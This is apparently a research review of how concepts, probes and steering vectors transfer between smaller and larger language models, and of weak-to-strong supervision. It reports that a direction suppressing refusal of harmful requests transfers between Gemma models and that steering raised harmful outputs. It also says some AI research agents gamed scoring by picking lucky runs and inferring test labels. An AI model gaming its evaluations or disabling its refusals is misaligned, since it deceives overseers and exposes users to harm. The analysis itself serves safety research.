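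The asymmetry also depends on which loss is used for comparison. A combination that starts with the small model's layers has only the small model's information, so the small model's own loss may be a fairer standard for it. By that standard, the penalty for mapping up is almost zero in GPT-2, 11% in Pythia and 30% in Gemma, while the figures for mapping down stay the same, so only Gemma shows the asymmetry. Chen and colleagues connected the Gemma models about three quarters of the way through and the other pairs nearer the middle, so the depth of the connection may matter as well as the models' sizes.

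### Carrying over a dictionary

The maps can also move a whole sparse autoencoder. The large model's activations are mapped down, the small model's SAE rewrites them as a sum of dictionary entries, and the result is mapped back up:

ŷ = (bP + p) + f₁(down(y)) · d₁P + f₂(down(y)) · d₂P + …

This is an SAE for the large model. Each old direction dᵢ becomes dᵢP, and each strength fᵢ depends on the large model's activations. Unlike a crosscoder, it needs no further training.

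The new dictionary can cover only as many dimensions as the small model has. To see why, take a small model with two activations, one for French and one for capitals, and a larger model with three, for French, abbreviations and shouting. If abbreviations and shouting are equally common, the best map up is

(a, b) → (a, b/2, b/2)

Every dictionary direction now lies in the plane where the second and third numbers are equal. In the larger model, "NASA" is (0, 1, 0) and "GO AWAY" is (0, 0, 1). The nearest point in the plane is (0, ½, ½) for both, so the dictionary can't be used to distinguish them, even if it has a million entries. A different map would give a different plane, but any plane misses one of the three dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a dictionary moved from the smaller model to the larger one misses at least 1,280 dimensions.

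The transferred dictionaries explained much less variance than the originals did in their own models. The share fell from 79% to 58% for Gemma, from 89% to 61% for GPT-2 and from 83% to 48% for Pythia. Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing dimensions partly explain the drop.

For GPT-2, the missing dimensions seem to account for only a small part of the loss added by the carried-over dictionary. Mapping GPT-2 medium's activations down to the small model's dimensions and back raises its loss by only 0.04, while using the carried-over dictionary raises it by 0.96. The difference probably arises because training rewards accurate round trips, so the map down can preserve information about the large model in combinations of activations that the small model rarely produces. The small model's dictionary has no entries for these combinations.

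The carried-over dictionary is still a good starting point for training a new one. For Pythia 160M, starting from it took 30–50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance. The entries also changed direction less during training than entries with random starting directions. Many of the small model's features therefore have close counterparts in the larger model.

### Which features carry over

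Chen and colleagues then asked which kinds of features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". An entry that was active on the original and all five rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. The others, such as an entry for food, counted as semantic.

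For each entry, they multiplied its strength on a token by its direct effect on the likelihood of the next token. They then correlated the products for the original entry in the small model with those for its translation in the large one. In GPT-2, structural entries carried over fairly consistently. Semantic entries varied more, with many carrying over very well and others hardly at all. The pattern was similar in Pythia and Gemma.

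Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their added dimensions for "increasingly specific semantic directions", while the structural core stays much the same. The data are compatible with this, but the experiment didn't test it. It followed only entries from the small model's dictionary, so it did not examine what the large model represents in its extra dimensions.

Splitting also doesn't obviously explain why some semantic entries failed. If the large model had split "food" into fruit, meat and bread, the map down to the small model could add the three together, and the translated food entry should still respond to mostly the same words. Failure would be more likely if the large model had reorganized the concept or if the map were inaccurate there.

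The map could well be less accurate for semantic features. Chen and colleagues point out that structural features are active more often and account for more of the variance, so preserving them reduces the training error more. A feature for commas, for example, affects the error on far more sentences than a feature for geometry does. Their classification of features as structural or semantic is also noisy. A feature that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural because the rewriting keeps that word.

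### Steering Gemma into other languages

For Pythia, Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's activation space, then applied a probe trained on the smaller model. The probe's average accuracy over eight datasets was about the same as that of a probe trained on the larger model. Probes limited to a few dictionary entries also transferred well in most cases, but did poorly on programming languages and human languages until the researchers retrained them.

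Steering vectors gave more mixed results. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on that language and on English. They used this vector to steer the model's answers to 163 English prompts, none of which asked for another language. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for eight of the 20:

| | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
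|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% | 76% | 63% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Latvian | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the larger model answered in the intended language 32% of the time with its own vectors and 22% of the time with the smaller model's. The results were uneven across languages. The smaller model's vectors worked in more than half of the answers for six languages and in at most 1% for eleven.

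A failed transfer is weak evidence that the larger model lacks the concept. In Czech, each model responds to its own vector but not to the other's, so both have a usable direction and the map fails to connect them. In French, the larger model hardly responds to its own vector but responds well to the smaller model's. It must represent French somehow, so the researchers probably found or applied its own vector poorly.

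Chen and colleagues found that vectors carried over better for languages that were more frequent in OpenWebText. They had also trained the maps on OpenWebText, and a map trained on hardly any Czech is unlikely to carry over a Czech vector well. The result might therefore come from the maps' training data, or it might mean that models of different sizes share common concepts more than rare ones. Training new maps on text with equal amounts of every language would show which explanation is right.

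### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, hypothesize that an affine map can approximately translate one model's activations into another's if both models use the same tokenizer and learn from the same data.

They imagine a universal space of features, larger than the space of either model. An input activates some of these features with strengths c, which together form a point z in the universal space. Each model then compresses z with its own matrix:

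x = zS + s (small model)

y = zL + l (large model)

To translate x into y, a map reverses S to recover z and then applies L.

This argument assumes that both models use the same features with the same strengths, which is close to assuming that their concepts are equally fine-grained. If the large model has separate strengths for abbreviations and shouting and the small model doesn't, the argument has no common list c to start from.

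Under this framework, a map from the small model to the large one generally can't be exact, even if both models have the same features. S compresses the universal space into fewer dimensions and loses part of z, which no map can restore. The large model keeps more dimensions, so it usually retains some of that lost part.

Bello and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 entries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They looked for a matrix that turns each direction in the larger model's dictionary into the corresponding direction in the smaller one's. The remaining error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices, which they call strong evidence.

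However, they matched the entries by number, which pairs unrelated entries. With 3,584 weights for each coordinate, a matrix can fit about 22% of the variation in 16,384 unrelated directions by chance. If every direction has length 1, as is common in such dictionaries, the expected error for two unrelated dictionaries is √(16,384 × 0.78), or about 113. The measured error is therefore close to the error expected by chance. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their weights were larger.

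The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues used features from the smaller Gemma's dictionary to steer the larger one: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing French. They also carried over a direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and found that it had about the same effect as the larger model's own. They estimated each point on their steering curves from only 15 responses.

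In a further test with multiple-choice questions, steering the larger model with carried-over vectors gave results that correlated highly with those from its own vectors on most tasks. This is limited evidence that the vectors transfer. The same model answered the same questions both times, so the results would correlate even if neither vector had any effect. The differences between the two sets of results were small, which is more informative, but they would also be small if both vectors were weak.

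Steering the larger model to write in capitals doesn't show whether its concept of capitals has split into narrower ones, because a blend of directions for abbreviations, constants and shouting might have the same effect as a single direction for capitals.

### Eleven concepts, including harm and sycophancy

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of values. Its eleven concepts include harmfulness, fairness, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The two closest to honesty are hallucination and sycophancy. Most of the experiments used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they test transfer between model families, not between sizes.

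The table shows the results of steering Llama 2 7B. For harmfulness, the figures are the share of 50 answers that a classifier judged harmful. For the other concepts, they are the average probability that the model chose the matching answer.

| | No steering | Own vector | Vector from Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 30% | 75% | 73% |
| Survival instinct | 34% | 60% | 60% |
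| Corrigibility | 64% | 91% | 91% |
| Refusal | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Hallucination | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| Sycophancy | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 75% | 73% | 73% |

The translated vectors worked about as well as the target model's own, but sometimes both had little effect. Sycophancy, for example, rose by less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues count only four failures in 216 cases, but their main results cover 108 combinations of concept, measure and pair of models, and in ten of these, steering moved the score in the wrong direction. All ten involve hallucination, sycophancy, refusal or immediate rewards. The target model's own vector failed in the same ten cases, so the problem was probably the steering vectors and not the translation.

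These results may overstate how well the maps work, because Huang and colleagues fitted each one on the same examples that defined the concept. When they fitted the map on examples of a different concept, Qwen2's harmfulness vector still made 94% of Llama 2's answers harmful. In the other five pairs of models, the share was 32–64%, compared with 88–98% for maps fitted on the harmfulness examples.

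A successful score on the fairness measure does not necessarily mean that a model's output has become more balanced. Huang and colleagues asked the models to describe a patient with a lung disease, counted how often the words "women" and "female" appeared, and treated a lower count as fairer. Steering reduced the figure for Llama 2 from 98% to between 54% and 64%, which is closer to an even balance. It also reduced the figure for Qwen2 from 44% to between 38% and 42%, which counts as a success even though it is further from balance.

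Huang and colleagues give numbers for small-to-large transfer only for harmfulness. Qwen2 0.5B gave harmful answers at most 54% of the time when steered with its own vector. The same vector, transferred to Qwen2 7B, produced harmful answers 86% or 88% of the time (the paper gives both figures), so it changed the larger model's output more than the smaller model's. A rough direction from a weak model can apparently trigger a behavior that the larger model carries out with its own, more detailed knowledge.

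Other studies with small and large models found similar effects. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They tested the seven concepts in the table other than harmfulness. They fitted the map between models on the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens, not on activations from inside the models. In most cases, the transferred vectors produced trends similar to those from the larger model's own vectors.

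Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM* that they transferred directions for harmful tool use to larger models in the same family, with up to 70 billion parameters, using maps fitted only on harmless inputs.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

Probes and steering vectors need maps in opposite directions. To use a small model's probe on a large model, researchers map the large model's activations into the small model's activation space and apply the probe there. To use a small model's steering vector, they map the vector into the large model's space and add it to that model's activations. In Gemma, the large-to-small map was much better than the small-to-large map, so probes should transfer better than steering vectors.

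Probes also seem to carry over better than steering directions between models of similar size. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved both, for truthfulness and positive sentiment, between three models from different families with 8, 9 and 12 billion parameters. They compared each transferred direction with the target model's own, setting the steering strengths so that both changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

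The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's advantage over guessing. The steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gap is partly an artifact, because the target probes were close to perfect and the AUROC scale compresses differences near its maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the test sentences less well than their neutral training text, which may have weakened the steering.

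Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering. Steering with the best probe direction for truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between average activations on true and false answers. So even if a small model's truth probe works on a larger model, adding the same direction may not make the larger model more truthful.

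### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues ask at what difference in size these transfers stop working, for example whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. There is some evidence that transfer is harder across larger gaps. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), circuits, the groups of components that together perform a task, transferred less well as the difference in size grew, and less well in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.

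A steering direction can nevertheless work in a model much larger than the one it came from. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) transferred a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a model doubt its own reasoning less often, so the model solves math problems with fewer words, but the direction doesn't represent a value.

Vitenko built the direction with an explainer made of two networks. One writes a plain-text description of a model's activations, and the other reconstructs the activations from the text. At 35 points in one solution where the small model was about to question its work, Vitenko changed the part of the description that predicted what would come next so that it predicted an ordinary next step. The steering direction was the average difference between the activations reconstructed from the edited and original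 descriptions.

| | 1.7B | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on 400 math questions | 30% | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| Change in accuracy on these (points) | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Change in accuracy on 128 competition problems (points) | −7.0 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |
| Variance the explainer recovers | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.39 | Not tested |
| Variance the maps keep without the explainer | – | 0.58 | 0.69 | Not tested |

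Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers slightly longer, so the savings come from the direction itself. The transferred direction even saved more tokens than directions Vitenko built from the activations of the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, although those came from a simpler method without the explainer. When Vitenko used the simpler method on both models, the direction from the 1.7-billion-parameter model saved 22% of tokens in the 8-billion-parameter model, while the larger model's own direction saved 27%.

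The explainer transferred much less well than the direction. To apply it to a larger model, Vitenko mapped that model's activations to the small model's, had the explainer describe and reconstruct them, and mapped the result back. This recovered a little over a third of the variance, compared with 63% in the small model.

It is tempting to conclude that the larger models have many concepts that the small explainer can't describe. But the maps alone already lose 42% of the variance for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 30-billion-parameter one. If the explainer then kept the same share as it does in its own model, the totals would be 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.37 and 0.69 × 0.63 = 0.43. The measured values of 0.33 and 0.39 are only slightly lower. Most of the drop could therefore come from two imperfect steps in a row. (The losses need not multiply like this, so the calculation is rough.)

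Another test gives more direct evidence that the explainer misses what is particular to the larger models. At about 960 points, the small model and a larger one had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. Vitenko checked whether the explainer's descriptions of the two models differed accordingly and found only weak positive correlations, between 0.07 and 0.19. The descriptions mostly reflected the shared text, and only slightly how the larger model would respond to it.

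The 30-billion-parameter model responds to a direction from the small model even though the small model's explainer captures less than half of the variance in its activations. Steering requires only that one direction has the right effect, so it can work even when the models differ greatly in everything else.

### Average effects and sub-cases

Successful steering shows that the larger model has a direction close to the translated one, and that adding the translated direction shifts the model's behavior on average. The behavior may not shift correctly in every case the concept covers.

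A direction moved from a smaller model to a larger one can leave out a rare sub-case. Suppose the small model has one direction for harmful requests, and the larger model has three perpendicular ones, for insults, scams and data theft. In the text used to fit the map between the models, 70% of the harmful requests are insults, 25% are scams and 5% are data theft. The map translates the small model's direction into a blend of the three in those proportions, which becomes 0.94, 0.34 and 0.07 when scaled to length 1. If the larger model refuses a request when steering pushes it at least 0.3 along the matching direction, it will refuse all insults and scams but no data theft, and would still refuse 95% of the harmful requests in a test with the same mix.

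The result would be different if the larger model had kept a general direction for harm as well as the three narrow ones. If the general direction is equally strong, it makes up 0.80 of the translated vector and steers all three kinds of request. Steering results for each kind would therefore also provide evidence about splitting. The general direction has probably been replaced if rare kinds of harm respond much less than common ones, and has probably survived if all respond about equally.

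Existing studies show that one direction can affect sub-cases very differently. On a set of 500 math problems, Vitenko's direction lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 3 points on average, with no loss at the easiest of five difficulty levels and a loss of 8 points at the hardest. In the largest model, the loss was 0.8 points on ordinary questions and 5.6 on competition problems.

Steering may reduce accuracy more on hard problems because more of the model's doubts about them are justified. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the model was about to begin a useful check, meaning one that would correct a wrong answer. Useful and useless doubt therefore differ in the activations, but the steering direction suppresses both. Vitenko tried two ways of preserving the useful checks, and neither improved the trade-off between accuracy and length.

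Sadeghi and Becker found a similar contrast when they steered their three models toward saying "I don't know". The share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" rose by 18–44 points when the answers varied across several askings of the same question, but by only 2–5 points when the models repeated the same wrong answer. Someone who wants a more honest model would probably care most about these confident errors.

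Neither study started from a value that researchers had defined in a small model and then checked its parts in a larger one. Such a test could work as follows for refusing harmful requests:

1. Collect requests for many kinds of harm, including rare ones. Add pairs that the larger model separates but the small one doesn't, which probes can identify. Also include harmless requests that resemble each kind, to detect reorganization.
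2. Steer the larger model with the small model's vector, with its own vector for harm in general, with its own vector for each kind of harm, and with a random vector. Adjust the strengths so that all of them disturb unrelated text equally.
3. Report the change for each kind of harm separately, and the worst result as well as the average.

Comparing a translated vector with the larger model's own vectors helps explain failures. Suppose a harm direction translated from the small model doesn't work for data theft. If the larger model's own data theft vector works, the translated direction has missed that sub-case. If neither works, steering may be unsuitable for data theft, as with Latvian in Gemma 2 9B. When only the translated vector fails, researchers could fit a new map between the models on text with more examples of data theft. If the translated vector then works better, that would suggest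 the old map was at fault. If nothing changes, the small model's harm direction may never have covered data theft.

Tests of refusal need to check both the model's text and its actions. Bonás and colleagues count a response as a violation if it contains a harmful tool call, even when the text refuses the request.

The test would need far more examples than these studies used. Huang and colleagues had 50 test questions for most concepts. If these were split equally among ten kinds of harm, each would have five. Even if steering worked on all five, the failure rate for that kind of harm could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). To bring this limit below 5%, steering would have to work on 59 out of 59 questions.

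## Training a larger model on a smaller model's judgments

A small model can also pass on a concept by labeling examples. Suppose it labels requests as harmful or harmless, and a larger model trains on the labels. If the small model's concept of harm is coarse or partly wrong, the larger model may learn the same mistakes. But the larger model may already have a better concept of harm, and the labels may be good enough for it to learn to apply that concept instead.

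In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an experiment to find out which happens. They saw it as a small-scale version of a future problem in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on true labels, and have it label new examples.
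2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train a copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 64% and the ceiling model 70%, the student has recovered 4 of the 10 points, a PGR of 40%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's labels worked as well as true ones.

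Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task comes closest to passing a value from a smaller model to a larger one.

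| Task | PGR with the supervisor's labels alone | Effect of the most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even for very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from 25% to nearly 80% (smallest supervisor, largest student) |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped, mostly for larger students |
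| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10–20 points |

(The paper's introduction says that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap with labels from a GPT-2-level model. The detailed results for the smallest supervisor give the lower figure of 25%.)

### Why reward modeling recovered least

Burns and colleagues list this as an open question, but they suspect it depends on how salient a concept is, or roughly how much it stands out inside the student. Their evidence is the extra training in the last row of the table. After learning to predict the text of the conversations, without any information about which answers people preferred, the students recovered more of the gap. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so this training may also have shown the students what good answers look like.

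People's preferences may also be partly arbitrary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. A method that relies on a model's own judgment instead of human labels did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems. If some of the preferences of ChatGPT's raters were arbitrary in this way, a student would have no concept of its own that matched them and could learn only what the supervisor had learned.

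The language benchmarks may have been easier because the students had probably seen similar questions and answers during pretraining. But this can't fully explain their success, because in an experiment with images, a student whose pretraining included no labels still recovered 42% of the gap.

Disagreement among raters is a less likely cause, because random errors in the test labels pull all three accuracies toward 50% in the same proportion, which leaves the PGR unchanged. If 20% of the labels are wrong, accuracies of 60%, 64% and 70% become 56%, 58.4% and 62%, and the PGR is still 40%.

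### Adopting a concept or imitating the supervisor

The student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, so a student that learned them perfectly would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. To do better, its answers have to differ from the supervisor's where the supervisor is wrong.

PGR doesn't measure how much a student imitates its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two students each get 64 right. Student A corrects four of the supervisor's errors and copies the rest of its answers, so it agrees with the supervisor on 96 questions. Student B corrects 20 errors and makes 16 new ones, so it agrees on only 64. Both students have the same PGR, but only student B seems to be using a concept of its own.

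Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students repeated some of the supervisors' errors. But larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorize them. A student can also share an error without imitating its supervisor, since two models can get a hard question wrong independently. To check for this, researchers could count how many of the supervisor's errors also appear in the ceiling model, which is the larger model trained on correct labels.

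The confidence remedy works by reducing imitation. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rises to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives a request a 30% chance of being harmful and the student predicts "harmful", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. In a few cases, the resulting students agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels they had trained on.

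Probes also suggest that the students already had a better concept than the supervisor's, and that training on the supervisor's flawed labels made it easier to detect. On some of the benchmarks, a probe trained with true labels on a base model's final activations was 72% accurate. After the model had trained on the flawed labels, a new probe was 78% accurate, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on true labels.

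Later work mostly supports this account. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the benchmarks and attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, where the student already knows some things the supervisor gets wrong. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved during pretraining and found that the ability to outperform a supervisor appears abruptly. However, *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that strong models trained directly on a weaker model's outputs learn to copy its mistakes.

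### Random errors and blind spots

Suppose half of a set of requests are harmful and 5% of the harmful ones involve data theft, so data theft makes up 2.5% of the total. A supervisor that mislabels a random 2.5% of the requests is 97.5% accurate, and so is one that mislabels only data theft, calling all of it harmless. The first supervisor still labels nearly all the data theft correctly, so a student with enough examples can learn the right rule. But the second supervisor's labels perfectly fit the rule "harmful, except for data theft", and no correctly labeled examples of data theft contradict it.

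A student model with finer concepts can more easily copy a blind spot in its teacher's judgments. Suppose the teacher labels data theft harmless but recognizes other harms. A student with only a general feature for harm can't represent this exception and will probably call data theft harmful despite the labels. If the student has a separate feature for data theft, it can learn the exception exactly.

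Burns and colleagues used simple linear classifiers for science questions to test how different kinds of label errors affect students. The supervisors could use only some of a model's activations, while the students could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisors' rules. These students improved little on their supervisors. Students trained on equally inaccurate labels with random errors did much better than the labels. The researchers then added random errors to one limited supervisor's labels. The students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been originally, so they had filtered out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

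Training whole models gave similar results. When the wrong labels were all on the longest texts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's. When the prompt stated the supervisor's answer, average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Burns and colleagues take this as a warning, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

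Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for a simple kind of student, which fits a linear layer to fixed features and measures error by squared distance:

student's error = A + (the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent)

Here A is the lowest error the student could reach with true labels. Suppose A is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, which splits into separate parts of 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than the supervisor's, but if it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. The formula doesn't cover training a whole model, but it supports the idea that a student with finer features can reproduce more of a supervisor's errors.

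*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that a student model can correct a wrong label if the example has many correctly labeled neighbors. If a model represents data theft requests and scams similarly, a mislabeled data theft request could have correctly labeled scams as neighbors, but if the model separates them clearly, most of the neighbors would be other data theft requests with the same wrong label.

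Requests that combine a harm the smaller model recognizes with one it misses could help the larger model learn to recognize both. If a scam also involves data theft, the smaller model may label it harmful because of the scam, and the larger model can learn to associate data theft with harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that such overlapping examples drive the larger model's improvement over the smaller one.

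Training on more weak labels can reduce the student's accuracy when the errors in those labels are systematic. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that students gain most from an intermediate number of weak labels, and cites experiments with language models in which adding more labels eventually eliminated the gain. Burns and colleagues also found in reward modeling that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once.

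A student can have a high PGR and still repeat all of the supervisor's errors on one concept. Suppose data theft makes up 2.5% of the test cases. The supervisor is 80% accurate and labels all data theft harmless, while the ceiling model is 95% accurate and labels all data theft correctly. A student that copies the supervisor on data theft and matches the ceiling model on everything else is 92.5% accurate. Its PGR is 12.5/15, or 83%, although it has corrected none of the supervisor's errors on data theft.

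### Errors concentrated in one group

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tests whether students correct their supervisors' errors when those errors are concentrated in a minority of cases. In the experiments, only the final layer of each image model was trained. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most land birds appear on land and most water birds over water, but about 5% of the training photos break this pattern. A supervisor trained on this dataset tends to rely on the background, so it makes more errors on photos that break the pattern.

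On average, students outperformed such supervisors on all four datasets when the students' training photos had the same imbalance. Surprisingly, the gain shrank when the students trained on more minority photos, probably because the supervisor had labeled these photos too, often wrongly. If a small model can't recognize data theft, having it label more examples of data theft could likewise make the student worse.

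Liu and colleagues' theory of these results is less encouraging for finer concepts. According to the theory, the student has a simpler representation of the background than the supervisor, which helps it ignore the supervisor's background-related errors. The student gains less when its representation of the background is more like the supervisor's. A larger language model with a detailed representation of data theft may be less able to ignore these errors.

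Compared with ordinary training on the supervisor's labels, retraining the students on the examples they were most confident about improved accuracy on the worst group by 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced photos and the student's photos were balanced, selecting the confident examples removed a larger share of the minority photos. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from dropping wrong labels instead of correcting them. No comparable study seems to exist for kinds of harm in language models.

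### Preference tasks in newer models

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and the students had 8 billion. Averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and model family, the ceiling was 2.2 points above the supervisors. Students trained in the ordinary way gained 1.2 points, a little over half of the gap.

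That is much better than the 10% that Burns and colleagues found, but the student and supervisor models here were far closer in size. The Llama models were also already trained as chat assistants, which probably gave them a clearer concept of helpfulness than a base model has. The result also varied by model family, with Llama students recovering over 80% of the gap and Qwen students doing slightly worse than their supervisors on average.

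Performance gap recovered (PGR) is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. On one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen supervisor was about 0.08 points below the ceiling, so a student that scored 0.82 points above the supervisor had a PGR of about 1,000%.

Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets in the same category. The students did better than their supervisors in 22 of 24 cases, but fell short of the ceiling by 6.4 points on average. About 1.2 of those points came from the supervisor's labels. The rest would have remained even if the students had been trained on true labels, because the datasets differ in their prompts, their answers and what their raters valued. A student can learn one dataset's version of harmlessness well from a small model and still apply it poorly to another dataset.

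Penalizing shifts in the student's activations away from the original model's nearly eliminated the drop in performance from weak labels. These students matched the ceiling on their own dataset, and weak labels lowered their scores on the others by only 0.2 points. This fits the idea that the useful concept comes mostly from the student's earlier training, and that unconstrained training on weak labels can damage it.

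In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that methods found by AI agents produced much larger gains. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a base model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days.

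The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by selecting lucky training runs or working out test labels from the scores. But the best method also beat the human-tuned methods on new math and code datasets. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, within the noise. That method uses the base model's preferences to correct the supervisor's labels, and those preferences were too weak to help. Salience therefore still seems to be a problem for preference tasks in large models.

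### When the student's own concept is the wrong one

The methods that now recover most of the gap in small open models generally rely less on the supervisor and more on the student. For example, *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's activations to predict which of the supervisor's labels are right. This works only if the student's most prominent concept is the intended one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that methods using no labels, or only labels for easier tasks, often pick up a different concept from the one the prompt asks about. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, when the prompt asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On news comments, most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about something else, such as sexual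 content. Combining several methods helped somewhat but not reliably. Similarly, a larger model that departs from a smaller model's labels on harm could be following a concept of rudeness.

The supervisor's labels alone can't determine which concept a student should follow. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs and identical supervisor labels, in which different students are best because the true labels differ. Telling the situations apart requires some true labels. In their theory, the number required depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. For harm, a few hundred labels from people might be enough if they cover the kinds of request the supervisor is blind to, but a random sample of 200 requests would contain only about five cases of data theft.

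## When a value defined on coarse concepts is applied to finer ones

A smaller model's labels can pass on mistakes to a larger model, such as calling all data theft harmless. A value can also fail in the larger model even if the smaller model's scores were right on average. Suppose developers score statements with a small model that distinguishes only true from false. A larger model may divide the true statements into candid and misleading ones, and a single score for "true" doesn't determine how each kind should be scored.

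### Many values fit one average

Suppose a coarse cell has the value V, and a larger model splits it into n finer cells. If these make up shares p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of the cases and have values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the coarse value requires only that

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ = V

One equation can't determine n numbers, so n − 1 of them remain free and the value is under-specified.

For example, let 98% of true statements be candid and worth 1, and let 2% be misleading and worth −4. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give the example of a chatbot that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. The average value of a true statement is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−4) = 0.90, and the coarse value records only this number. Other assignments fit it equally well:

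| Value of a candid statement | Value of a misleading statement | Average with 2% misleading | Average with 60% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −4.00 | 0.90 | −2.00 |
| 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
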